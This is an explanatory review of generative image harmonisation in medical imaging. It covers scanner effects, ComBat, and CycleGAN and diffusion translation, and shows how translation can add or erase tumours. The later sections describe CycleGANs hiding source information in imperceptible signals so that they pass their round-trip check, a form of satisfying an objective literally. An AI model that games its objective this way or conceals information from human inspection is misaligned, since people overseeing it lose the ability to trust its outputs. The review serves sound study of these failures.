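# Generative harmonisation of medical images across scanners, and the artefacts it can put into training data

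## Why scanners differ and how their images are made comparable

Harmonisation in medical imaging reduces differences between images, or between measurements taken from them, that come from the equipment and not from the patient. Two scanners rarely produce the same picture of the same body. The part of an image or measurement that is due to the machine, its settings or its site is the scanner effect, which statisticians often call a "batch effect", following usage in genomics. Human readers can mostly look past it, but it often affects the output of diagnostic models, the neural networks that outline tumours or flag suspicious mammograms. One remedy is to have another network redraw each image as if a different scanner had taken it. This can help the diagnostic model, but it can also add features that the patient does not have or remove real ones.

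### How one body gives several images

In computed tomography (CT), for example, the same raw X-ray measurements can produce different images depending on the reconstruction kernel, the filter the computer applies when it turns measurements into an image. A "hard" kernel keeps fine detail but also a lot of noise, while a "soft" one smooths both. Doctors often gauge emphysema, a disease that destroys the walls of the lung's air sacs, by the share of lung voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional scan) below −950 on the CT density scale, where air is −1000 and water is 0. Krishnan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography*, computed that share for participants in a large American lung screening trial. The median was 6.60% with a soft Siemens kernel and 20.02% with a hard one. The lungs were the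 same, but the hard kernel's extra noise pushed many more voxels below −950.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can vary in more ways, and the brightness of an ordinary MRI voxel has no fixed unit. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) lists the manufacturer, the strength of the magnet, the receiver coils, the timing of the radio pulses and the reconstruction software among the causes of variation. Using the same settings on two manufacturers' scanners does not remove the differences, because each manufacturer implements the pulse sequence in its own way.

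In *A Comparative Study of Consistency on 1.5-T to 3.0-T Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 30 people were each scanned on three machines. Their average brain volume was about 1,152 cubic centimetres on a Philips scanner, 1,137 on a GE scanner and 1,184 on a United Imaging scanner (the paper prints cubic millimetres, evidently by mistake). The Philips and GE scanners have 3-tesla magnets and the United Imaging scanner has a 1.5-tesla magnet, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of field strength from that of the maker. Evidence on field strength is mixed. In *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, the volume of every region differed significantly between makers and between field strengths, while the receiver coil made little difference. The studies gathered in *Estimation of reference curves for brain atrophy and analysis of robustness* report effects ranging from minimal ones on global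 volumes to clear ones in regions such as the cerebellum and thalamus.

Images of pathology slides vary because laboratories stain tissue differently and because scanners render the same stain differently. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the scanner by scanning the same 48 stained slides on five scanners. Colour, contrast and texture all changed. They also ran a model that marks cancer and the surrounding tissue, and compared its maps of the same tissue across scanners using the Dice score, a measure of overlap that reaches 100% when two outlines coincide. The maps agreed to only about 85% on average, and to about 76% for the worst pair of scanners. The differences between scanners were clear only when Ryu and colleagues compared images of the same piece of tissue. When they pooled the images without matching them, the scanners looked much alike. Travelling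 subjects, people scanned on several machines within a short time, are valuable in radiology for the same reason, because the differences between their images are mostly scanner effects.

### Why a model trained at one site can fail at another

A network processes an image as an array of numbers. Training fits the network, and the score threshold for an alarm, to the numbers that the training scanners produce.

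Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms taken on three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The detector scores each examination from 0 to 100. At a threshold of 23, the best single threshold for the pooled data, it flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% on Philips images. The detector's manufacturer said the training images had come mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Radiologists had found 33 of the 35 Philips cancers, so most of them were detectable.

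Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised its figure to 77.1%, still below the 87.8% for Siemens with its own threshold. The machines imaged different women, and an estimate based on 35 cancers is imprecise. Blum and colleagues also present the lack of Philips training images only as a hypothesis, alongside image processing and positioning. But after they adjusted for age, breast density and other patient characteristics, the Philips scores were still about ten points lower on average, which is hard to attribute to differences between the patients.

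*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's mammography model at 12 British sites, where a shift in the data made it necessary to recalibrate the model's threshold. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a different reconstruction algorithm, kernel or software version may lower a detection tool's sensitivity or increase its false alarms, so a hospital can face similar problems without buying a new scanner. Image quality can also matter more than the site. In the fetal brain MRI competition described in *Advances in automated fetal brain MRI segmentation and biometry*, accuracy differed by about 0.075 Dice (on a scale from 0 to 1) between the best and worst sites, and by about 0.10 between the highest and lowest image quality.

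If most patients with a disease come from hospital A and most healthy volunteers from hospital B, a model trained on their images can score well by recognising the scanner rather than the disease. Such a model appears accurate on data from these hospitals but fails at a third. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe this danger in *Image harmonization* and note that learning algorithms detect scanner effects much more easily than biological ones.

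### Three remedies and what each one alters

Hospitals can agree on machines and settings before scanning, but this doesn't help with scans already in the archive. Researchers can make those comparable by correcting the measurements taken from them, changing what information the model retains, or changing the pixels.

ComBat, a statistical method that came to brain imaging from genomics, corrects measurements and leaves the images untouched. Its input is a table of numbers, for instance the thickness of the cortex in each brain region of each patient. For patient *j* at site *i* and measurement *v*, Hu and colleagues write its model as

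$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + x_{ij}^{T}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

Here α is a baseline common to all sites, and *x*β is the part that known facts about the patient, such as age and sex, predict. The site contributes a shift, γ, and a scaling, δ, which stretches or shrinks the remaining scatter ε. ComBat estimates these terms, subtracts the predicted part and the site's shift, divides the remainder by the site's scaling, and adds the predicted part back:

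$$y_{ijv}^{\text{ComBat}} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \hat{\alpha}_v - x_{ij}^{T}\hat{\beta}_v - \gamma_{iv}^{*}}{\delta_{iv}^{*}} + \hat{\alpha}_v + x_{ij}^{T}\hat{\beta}_v$$

In an invented example, a brain structure measures 3.5 millilitres, and ComBat's model expects 3.0 for a patient of that age and sex. The site's measurements are 0.2 millilitres too high and spread 1.5 times too widely. Subtracting the expected volume and the 0.2 offset leaves 0.3. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.2, and adding back the expected 3.0 gives a corrected volume of 3.2 millilitres. Because estimates from a small site are unreliable, ComBat assumes that the site effects on different measurements come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards that distribution's mean.

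The method needs little computation and is easy to interpret. However, it requires a fair number of scans from every scanner, so it cannot correct images of the first patient from a new scanner. If one hospital has sicker patients and illness is not among the known facts included in the model, the estimated shift for that site will include some of the disease's effect.

Invariant feature learning changes the diagnostic model. Before the model gives an answer, it turns the image into a long list of numbers called features, and the aim is to make it impossible to identify the scanner from them. (Yang and colleagues use "feature-level" for ComBat and related methods, because they count measurements such as cortical thickness as features.) One method, unlearning, trains the model until a second network can no longer identify the scanner from the features. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner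 Sensitive* (2025) shows that large general-purpose pathology networks are still biased by the scanner, and reduces this bias by adding a penalty while adapting them to predict a lung cancer mutation.

Others correct the features afterwards. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, leave the network unchanged and estimate the shift the scanner causes in the features from other regions of the same slide. This cut the distance between features of the same tissue by 16.3 to 38.5%, so well over half of it remained.

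Pushing a model too hard towards consistency can make its results worse. Ryu and colleagues altered the colours and textures of their training images and penalised the model whenever its output changed. Agreement between scanners rose from about 85% to as much as 90%. When they made the penalty too heavy, the segmentation got worse, because a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same trivial answer everywhere. In *A Target-Free Harmonization Method for MRI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that methods that align features may neglect clinically important anatomy.

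Image translation changes the pixels. A trained network redraws an image from one scanner, the source, to look like an image from another, the target. The main advantage is that one corrected image can serve many purposes. In *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial*, Krishnan, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied it to 105,191 CT scans from a trial that had used 23 scanner models at 33 institutions, then measured emphysema, muscle and fat on the same corrected set. The typical gap in emphysema between matched hard and soft Siemens images fell from 11.4 percentage points to 1.6. ComBat would need a separate fit for each new kind of measurement, and an invariant model usually serves only the task it was trained for. An existing model can use a translated scan without being retrained. A doctor can also examine the scan visually, which isn't possible with a list of features.

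### How a network learns to redraw an image

Many translation systems are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two networks trained together. The generator produces an image. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real one from the target scanner and scores how real it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that score higher, until the generated images resemble those from the target scanner.

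Paired training uses images of the same anatomy in both appearances, so researchers can compare the model's output with the real target image voxel by voxel. The pairs come from travelling subjects, who are scanned on more than one machine, or from CT scans reconstructed in two ways from the same raw data. Pairs are expensive to collect, so training sets can be small. DeepHarmony, an early MRI system that Yang and colleagues describe, was trained on 12 people scanned on two machines.

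Unpaired training needs only a set of images from each scanner, taken from different patients. There is no correct output to compare each converted image with, so the method needs another check. CycleGAN, the standard choice, trains one generator to convert images from source to target and another to convert them back, and penalises any difference between the original image and the one converted back. This penalty discourages the loss of information, but it does not directly test the image produced by the first conversion, which is the one people use. *BlindHarmony* (2023) points out that CycleGAN can treat fine structure in a brain scan as part of the scanner's style, and so distort it.

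Unlike GANs, diffusion models can work without a discriminator. During training, the computer adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse them. To produce an image, the network starts from noise and gradually removes it. For harmonisation, the anatomy of the source scan and a code for the target scanner guide this process. Training tends to be more stable than with GANs. Kaiser, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in nuclear medicine*, write that GANs are fast and produce sharp images but may struggle with unusual, disease-related changes, while diffusion models preserve more variety but run more slowly. A diffusion model still fills in detail from what it learned on other people's scans, so it can still invent features that are not in the source scan.

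### Synthesis artefacts and hallucinations

A synthesis artefact is any feature of a translated image that the network produced and that was not in the patient or the original scan. Some are easy to see. In earlier work by Krishnan's group, translation added spurious marks outside the circular field of view of GE scans, and *Segmentation-Renormalized Deep Feature Modulation for Unpaired Image Harmonization* (2021) describes translations that swapped light and dark tissue.

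A hallucination is a synthesis artefact that changes an image's content by adding plausible anatomy or disease, or by removing real anatomy or disease. Matching the overall look of the target images makes hallucinations more likely, because the discriminator scores only whether an image could belong to the target collection, not whether it accurately shows the patient. Yang and colleagues warn that subtle hallucinations are hard to detect with existing measures.

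Acquisition artefacts arise during scanning, before any translation, for example when a patient moves, a metal implant causes streaks or a slice is missing. In the lung trial project, Krishnan and colleagues discarded 1,803 scans for these and similar faults before translation. After processing, they looked at every image again and rejected 999 from the soft-kernel set and 676 from the hard-kernel set. Some of those later failures may come from a separate step that filled in muscle and fat beyond the edge of the scan, so the counts do not give a failure rate for translation alone. This kind of inspection catches broken images, but it could miss a small, realistic nodule in the image of a patient who does not have one.

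### Two uses of translation

Image translation can prepare training data for a scanner that has no labelled images. Suppose a hospital wants a model for its own scanner, but its only images with tumours outlined by hand come from another scanner. Developers can translate these images to look as if they came from the hospital's scanner, keep the original labels, and train the model on the result. *Image Translation-Based Unsupervised Cross-Modality Domain Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) does this between two kinds of MRI, then uses the trained model to label real images of the target kind and adds those labels to the next round of training.

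Reusing an image's original label after translation assumes that the label still fits the new image. Mata, Ryoo and Turbell (2025) note in *Image Translation with Kernel Prediction Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, a general computer vision paper, that unpaired methods do not guarantee this. If the generator has erased a tumour, the outline surrounds healthy-looking tissue that is still labelled "tumour", and a model trained on that image learns from the error. If that model is then used to label more images, the error can spread to scans that a generator never altered.

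The other use leaves the diagnostic model fixed and changes each new scan just before the model processes it. The source is the new scanner, and the target is the scanner that produced the training data. *Medical Image Harmonization Using Deep Learning Based Canonical Mapping* (2020) uses CycleGAN in this way for brain scans from a new site. *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021) tests it on heart scans alongside histogram matching, an older technique that only reassigns brightness values. Kim and colleagues, who have no target images, generate many appearances for a few labelled source scans and keep the one on which the fixed model scores best.

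Translating a patient's scan before a model analyses it can help a lot, because the model may do very badly on images from a different scanner. In one comparison in *Segmentation-Renormalized Deep Feature Modulation*, a segmentation network's Dice score fell from 0.60 on its own scanner's images to 0.37 on another's. If the translation erases a tumour, the error affects the reading of one patient, and the diagnostic model is unchanged and the original scan can still be checked. However, a generator with a systematic fault will repeat the error for patient after patient. In a training set, the same error becomes part of the model and can affect people whose own scans were never translated.

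## Tumours added and removed: the 2018 FLAIR-to-T1 experiment

Whether a generator removes or adds signs of disease depends partly on which patients are in the two image sets it learns from. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) tested this on brain MRI in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained networks to convert FLAIR scans into T1 scans and varied the share of target images that contained a tumour. CycleGAN tended to remove tumours when few target images had them, and to add tumours to healthy brains when many did.

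### What each loss rewards

A loss is a score that training tries to improve. In the formulas below, *a* is a source image, *b* is a real target image, *f* is the generator that converts source to target, and 𝔼 means an average over images. The discriminator *D* gives each image a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

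$$\mathbb{E}_{b}[\log D(b)] + \mathbb{E}_{a}[\log(1 - D(f(a)))]$$

The first term is highest when real images get values near 1, and the second when generated images get values near 0. Meanwhile, training adjusts the generator to minimise the adversarial loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}[-\log D(f(a))]$$

This loss is low when the discriminator rates the converted images as real. Neither formula compares *f(a)* with *a*, so a generator that ignored its input and produced realistic brain images at random would do just as well, as long as those images varied in the same way as the ones in the target collection.

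CycleGAN's second generator, *g*, converts images back, and the cycle-consistency loss is the penalty for any difference after the round trip:

$$|g(f(a)) - a|$$

A matching term covers the other direction. Neither term tests *f(a)* itself. A generator can erase a tumour and still satisfy this loss by hiding information about it in the converted image, in a form that *g* can use but people do not notice.

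The paired GAN, which Cohen and colleagues call CondGAN, gives the discriminator the source image as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}[\log D(b,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a}[\log(1 - D(f(a),a))]$$

The discriminator now estimates whether two images belong together. In real pairs, a tumour in one image comes with a tumour in the other, so erasing it from one makes the pair look mismatched. Some bias can remain, because a discriminator trained on few tumour pairs may devote little of its capacity to them.

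The last method has no discriminator. It minimises the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between the pixels of the converted image and those of the true target image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,b)}\lVert f(a) - b\rVert_1$$

This score rewards the correct brightness at each point. Where several values are plausible, the best guess is their median, so the results tend to be smooth. The score does not depend directly on how common tumours are in the target collection, but the method works only with paired images.

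### 33 models and one judge

Cohen and colleagues converted FLAIR scans to T1-weighted scans. T1 scans show anatomy clearly, while FLAIR scans suppress the signal from fluid so that many lesions stand out as bright areas. They used simulated slices from BRATS 2013, a public brain tumour dataset that provides both kinds of scan for each slice, so they could compare every converted slice with its matching T1 slice.

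The experiment used 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours. The training sets came from 1,400 of these, and the other 300, 53% of which had tumours, were held out for testing. The share of slices with tumours in the target training set was varied across 11 levels, from 0% to 100%. Training each of the three methods at each level gave 33 models.

For CycleGAN, half of the source slices had tumours at every step, and only the target set changed. The other two methods need paired images, so their source and target sets always had the same share of tumours. The mismatch was therefore between source and target for CycleGAN, and between training and test data for the paired methods. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because CycleGAN was also trained without pairs.

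A small neural network, used in place of a doctor, classified each converted slice as healthy or tumour. It was right 80% of the time on the test set. Cohen and colleagues also measured the average pixel error against the true T1 slice.

With CycleGAN, the classifier labelled more of the converted slices as tumours as the share of tumour slices in the target set rose. An unbiased method would have given the same result at every step, because the test slices never changed. If the classifier makes errors equally often in both directions, it would label 80% of a set of only tumour slices as tumours, and 20% of a set with none, so its errors make the effect look smaller than it is. A visual comparison with the true slices confirmed that tumours had appeared and disappeared, which the classifier's labels alone could not establish because it could also react to odd textures in generated images.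 Some of the added tumours were hard to spot.

The paired GAN's classifications were more stable, but its pixel error still varied with the training mix. In the published examples from both GANs, tumours gradually appear and grow as the target share rises. This happens even in slices that the classifier labelled correctly for all 33 models, so a tumour can change size without changing the label. That would matter for a model trained to outline or measure tumours.

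L1 was the most consistent, but it failed to convert tumour slices properly when its training set had no tumours. Unlike CycleGAN, the L1 network was not rewarded for removing tumours, but it had never learned what a tumour that is bright on FLAIR should look like on T1. An L1 network trained only on tumour slices could still convert healthy ones, probably because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a disease absent from the training data could cause the same failure. They recommend against direct interpretation of translated images, for example by doctors, without tools to verify the translation.

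### How a difference in patients erases tumours

Suppose 50 of 100 source scans show a tumour, but only 10% of the target scans do. If the converted images match the target collection perfectly, 10 of the 100 show a tumour, so at least 40 of the original 50 tumours have disappeared. More have disappeared if the generator also adds tumours to healthy brains, which it can do because the adversarial loss depends on how many images show a tumour, not on which patients have one. If developers keep the original labels, at least 40 of the 50 training images labelled "tumour" show none.

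More generally, if a share *p* of source scans and a smaller share *q* of target scans show a disease, a perfect match erases at least

$$\frac{p - q}{p}$$

of the cases. The ratio between the shares matters more than the gap. If 1% of source scans and 0.5% of target scans show cancer, a perfect match erases half of the cancers, although this changes only one image in 200. Someone who checked 100 converted scans at random would probably not come across a single erased cancer.

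Translation can instead add disease when the target collection has more of it than the source. This can happen when a hospital translates new scans to resemble the training images of an existing diagnostic model, because developers often add extra cases of disease to a training set. If half of the training images show cancer but only 10 of 1,000 new screening scans do, matching that proportion exactly would add cancer to at least 490 of the 990 healthy scans.

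The adversarial loss pushes the generator in this direction from the start. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the value

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{generated}}(x)}$$

where the two *p*'s are how common such an image is among real and generated images. In the example with 100 scans, assume that the converted images are perfect except that half of them still show tumours. An image with a tumour then gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, and one without gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. With natural logarithms, the generator's loss is 1.79 for a tumour image and 0.44 for a tumour-free one, so erasing a tumour lowers the loss for that image by 1.35. The advantage shrinks as tumours disappear. When 10% of the converted images show one, every image gets 0.5 and the pressure stops.

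The cycle-consistency loss works against this, but it may be too weak for a small tumour. Suppose the tumour covers 2% of the image and differs from healthy tissue by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If *g* fails to restore it, the average error per pixel rises by 0.006. Even if the developers multiply this loss by ten, a common choice, erasing the tumour adds 0.06 to the total loss and subtracts 1.35 from it.

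### Why real training stops short

These calculations assume an ideal discriminator and complete training. In *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks*, a review of cancer imaging, Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) explain that generated images should in theory become indistinguishable from real ones, so that the discriminator gives every image a score of 0.5. Getting GAN training to reach this point in practice is an open research problem.

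A real discriminator has limited capacity and learns from a limited number of images. Many discriminators score small patches separately, so they respond more to local texture than to the share of patients with a tumour. Differences in brightness, contrast and noise affect every image, so they provide a much stronger training signal than a rare lesion. The generator can fix these differences by changing similar tissue in a similar way everywhere, but to erase a tumour it must detect the tumour and draw plausible tissue in its place. Many systems also include an identity loss, which penalises the generator for altering images that already have the target appearance.

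The experiment shows that the match can be incomplete. In some of the published tumour slices, the classifier still found a tumour after conversion by every model, including the CycleGAN trained on a target set with no tumours. The example's figure of 40 erased tumours therefore assumes a perfect match and does not predict how a real system would perform. A partly trained generator may also shrink some tumours instead of removing them, leaving their outlines too large.

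### From MRI contrasts to scanners

Cohen and colleagues call their demonstration a caricature, and few hospitals would choose a target collection in which nobody, or everybody, has a tumour. But the trend also appeared at the proportions in between, and patient populations often differ between sites. A cancer centre images more tumours than a general hospital, and a memory clinic's patients are older than a university's volunteers.

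A stronger objection is that the experiment translated between MRI contrasts, not between scanners. Going from FLAIR to T1 changes the brightness of most tissue, so the generator must redraw nearly everything. T1 images from two scanners differ much less, so a generator that mostly copies its input is already nearly right. The simulated data also consisted of healthy brains with tumours added, whereas a real tumour can affect the whole brain. We therefore cannot use the size of the 2018 effect to predict the size of the effect in scanner harmonisation. But both tasks use the same adversarial loss, which rewards images for matching the target patients as well as the target scanner.

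Some evidence from real scanners involves age instead of tumours. The brain's grey matter shrinks throughout adulthood. If the source patients are mostly old and the target patients mostly young, a generator can lower its loss by making old brains look younger. Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues (2023), in *A three-dimensional deep learning model for inter-site harmonization of structural MR images*, trained CycleGANs on T1 scans of healthy adults from six machines, where the mean age per machine ranged from 30 to about 70. When they did not account for the age differences, the converted images lost a significant part of the age-related variation.

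Information was lost even though the images were ordinary research scans, the source and target had the same contrast, and the researchers had first trained the generator to copy its input. Such loss can therefore occur without an extreme dataset or a change of contrast. Roca and colleagues published no figures for this comparison, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The same argument applies to scanner faults. St-Jean, Viergever and Leemans (2020) note in *Harmonization of diffusion MRI data sets with adaptive dictionary learning* that if table vibration has left artefacts in every target scan, a harmonisation method may add the same artefacts to the source scans.

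Their own method learns a collection of small image patches, then rebuilds each scan from a few of them while penalising differences from the original. It does not use a discriminator. They simulated swelling in part of the brain in scans of four people, although no training scan contained it. After harmonisation, one version of the method left the size of the swelling consistent with the original in all four cases, and the other weakened the swelling in two. Simulated swelling is a simpler test than a real tumour, but the result suggests that harmonisation can preserve a condition missing from the training data if the method stays close to the source scan.

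### Balanced sampling

One remedy is to change which images the networks receive during training. Roca and colleagues divided the scans into age ranges and set the probability of drawing from each range so that the source and target images had the same age distribution at every training step. The discriminator then could not use age to tell converted images from real ones, so the generator was no longer rewarded for changing a person's apparent age. Discarding scans of people outside a shared age range would also balance the groups, but it would leave less varied training data.

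With balanced sampling, harmonisation barely changed the correlation between age and grey matter volume, which was −0.816 before and −0.821 after. A neuroradiologist also rated 30 of these scans before and after conversion for signs such as brain shrinkage and enlarged fluid spaces, without knowing which versions had been converted. The two sets of ratings agreed closely.

*IGUANe* (Roca, Kuchcinski and colleagues, 2024) later extended the idea to 11 scanners, whose groups had mean ages from 25 to 72. One generator converts images from every source scanner to a single reference appearance, but each source scanner has its own discriminator. The researchers can then balance each source group against the reference group separately, which would not be possible with a single discriminator receiving a mixture of all the sources.

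Balancing tumours is harder than balancing age. Every scan comes with the patient's age, but a hospital may not know which of its target scans contain a tumour, and a lack of labels is often the reason for using translation. A diagnosis from the medical record would be enough, since balancing does not require an outline of the tumour. Another problem is that there may be few tumour scans to draw from. In the earlier example, if 10 of 100 target scans show a tumour, raising the tumour share to half means drawing each tumour scan nine times as often as each healthy one. The discriminator could memorise those ten tumours, and the generator might then make other tumours look like them.

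Equal shares also do not guarantee that each patient keeps the right diagnosis, because a generator could erase a tumour from one patient's scan and add one to another's without changing the total. Balanced sampling removes one cause of altered disease, but training still relies on the cycle-consistency loss to preserve each patient's features. Researchers can also balance only the differences they know about. Neither of Roca's training sets included patients with tumours, so the results for age do not show how well balancing protects lesions.

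Yang and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that GAN-based harmonisation may add or suppress subtle biological differences, because it aligns whole collections of images without an explicit requirement to preserve biology. They think CycleGAN reduces this risk but does not remove it. They also warn of mode collapse, in which a generator produces too narrow a range of images. Because MRI datasets are small and their images are similar, a generator may lose features specific to one person even when the patient groups are balanced.

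Where patient groups differ strongly between sites, Yang and colleagues prefer methods such as ComBat, in which researchers can enter age, sex and diagnosis explicitly. But if every patient with dementia were scanned on one machine and every healthy volunteer on another, no method, including a network trained to ignore the scanner, could distinguish the effects of the disease from those of the machine using the data alone. Scans of travelling subjects can help to separate the two.

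### Translated images as training data

Cohen and colleagues were warning about images that people interpret directly. They did not want to discourage using these losses for data augmentation, which means creating extra training images to improve another model. A few wrong images among many good ones may do little harm, and a model with very little real data may gain more from the variety than it loses from the errors.

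Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2019) wanted a model to outline lung tumours on MRI but had outlined MRI scans from only six patients for training. In *Cross-modality (CT-MRI) prior augmented deep learning for robust lung tumor segmentation*, they describe converting CT scans of 377 other lung cancer patients into imitation MRI and keeping the tumour outlines that experts had drawn on the CT scans. They report that the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses preserve common structures but not tumours, which vary greatly from patient to patient. Everyone in both groups had lung cancer, so a difference in how many patients had the disease cannot explain why tumours disappeared.

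To preserve the tumours during conversion, the researchers added a third loss term. Two extra networks outline the tumour, one on the CT scan and one on the converted image, and training penalises differences between their outlines and between their internal representations of the image. The table gives the Dice scores for three segmentation networks, tested on scans from 22 new patients. The researchers chose the best model using validation scans, which the patient counts imply were later scans of the same six patients used in training.

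| Segmentation network | Scans | Real MRI only | CycleGAN images added | Tumour-preserving images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | Test | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| U-Net | Validation | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Residual FCN | Test | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Residual FCN | Validation | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Dense FCN | Test | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Dense FCN | Validation | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

On new patients, adding the CycleGAN images helped all three networks, though only slightly for two of them, so flawed translations can be useful when the alternative is to train on six people. On later scans of those six, which the real training images already represented well, the same images made all three networks worse. The tumour-preserving images gave much better results on new patients. They were useful even without real images, since a U-Net trained only on them scored 0.72 on the test scans.

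The test group was small, its scores varied widely between scans, and converting CT to MRI is a larger change than converting between two MRI scanners. Even so, the results suggest that augmenting training data with translated images can improve a model despite their errors, though much of the possible benefit depends on whether the labelled structure is still there after translation. The extra loss can enforce this only for structures that someone has outlined on the source scans, so it would not protect a second, unlabelled disease in the same patient.

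## Source information hidden in translated images

Hidden information can let CycleGAN erase a feature and still satisfy its round-trip penalty. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) first reported this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, after finding such information in maps generated from aerial photographs. Steganography means concealing a message inside an ordinary-looking picture or text.

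### Dots on a grey roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One generator, *f*, turned photographs into maps, and the other, *g*, turned maps into photographs. The researchers gave *f* a photograph it had not seen in training, then passed the resulting map to *g*. The photograph *g* produced was nearly identical to the original. It had the same pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey.

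A map does not record the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so many different photographs fit the same map. The visible map therefore could not have contained the information *g* needed to place the dots. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph, and with CycleGANs trained on other datasets.

When the researchers zoomed in on the plain areas of the generated map, they found small variations in brightness. They amplified these with adaptive histogram equalisation, which increases contrast separately in each small region of an image. A fine texture appeared in areas that had looked empty, but it did not appear in a real map treated the same way.

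To test whether *g* used this texture, they added random noise *z* to the map and measured how much the returned photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(a) + z) - g(f(a)) \rVert_1$$

*V* almost reached its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, or about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. People would not notice such a change. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint high-frequency signal, which varied from pixel to pixel, and not in the roads and buildings visible on the map.

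In another test, the researchers edited a tree into a grass field, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, *g* returned a photograph with both trees. The change for one tree extended far beyond the tree's position, and adding it to a different map did not reliably produce a tree.

Finally, they forged the signal by choosing a photograph and an unrelated map, then adjusting the map's pixels until *g* produced the photograph. This worked with almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original.

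### Why training rewards a hidden signal

If *f* leaves out the dots, *g* cannot restore them and the cycle-consistency loss rises. If *f* draws them visibly, the discriminator can detect that the image is not a real map, which raises the adversarial loss. A faint pattern keeps both losses low, and because the two generators train together, *f* can learn to encode the dots in one while *g* learns to decode it. Nobody programmed this, and "hiding" implies no intention, since training favours whatever lowers the total loss. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases where a system satisfied the literal terms of its task without solving it as its developers wanted.

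A translated image has plenty of room for hidden source information. A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 brightness values. Raising or lowering each value by one level could store 65,536 bits, or about 8 kilobytes, which is enough for a small compressed picture.

A good round trip therefore shows only that *g* can recover the original, and the translated image may still be wrong. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019), a CycleGAN converted frames from a driving game into maps that colour each pixel by object type. It gave a car the colours for building and tree, but the return generator still restored the car perfectly.

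If *g* can restore an erased tumour in the same way, even the small penalty of 0.06 in the earlier calculation disappears.

Translation can hide source information even when both image types contain similar amounts of detail, as scans from two MRI scanners do. Bashkirova and colleagues found this when translating between two computer-generated actors who performed the same actions against the same background, so that each image had one correct counterpart. There is less to hide in such cases than when translating a photograph into a map, which contains far less detail. The return generator was much less sensitive to noise than the one for the driving game (6.5 against 447), although scores from such different images are only roughly comparable.

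In some scanner pairs, one image also contains information that the other lacks. For example, a perfect round trip from a hard CT kernel to a soft one and back would have to restore noise that a real soft image does not show. The incentive to hide source information also applies to methods other than the original CycleGAN. Yang and colleagues note that IGUANe, the 11-scanner method described earlier, uses backward generators to enforce cycle consistency.

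### Tests on medical images

In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to create microscope images of cell nuclei from masks, which mark where the nuclei should be. One generated image showed only one nucleus, yet the return generator rebuilt almost the entire mask from it. A missing nucleus hardly affects how realistic an image looks, so the discriminator is unlikely to penalise it.

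Utz and colleagues then trained a segmentation network only on generated images, using the masks recovered by the return generator as labels, and tested it on real images. With an ordinary CycleGAN, these labels included nuclei that were not visible in the images. To prevent this, they removed the highest-frequency half of the image content before it reached the return generator during CycleGAN training. The share of the segmentation network's detections that were correct rose from 74.3% to 94.0%. The network found slightly fewer of the real nuclei, 61.1% instead of 63.7%, but the F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 68.6% to 74.0%. On a second dataset with less varied nuclei, F1 rose only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

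A kidney study, *Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (2021), found a hidden signal in translations between tissue stains. The researchers translated images stained for CD68, which marks immune cells called macrophages, to PAS and back. PAS is a general stain that shows parts of some macrophages but does not mark them specifically. Without added noise, the macrophage markings returned to their original places. When the researchers added noise to the intermediate PAS image, the markings moved to other plausible places while the tissue structure stayed the same.

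The researchers used these altered images as extra training data for a network that outlines glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units. The network's F1 score on CD68 slides rose from 0.853 to 0.878, probably because it learned to ignore the markings. The same images would be poor training data for a model that counts macrophages.

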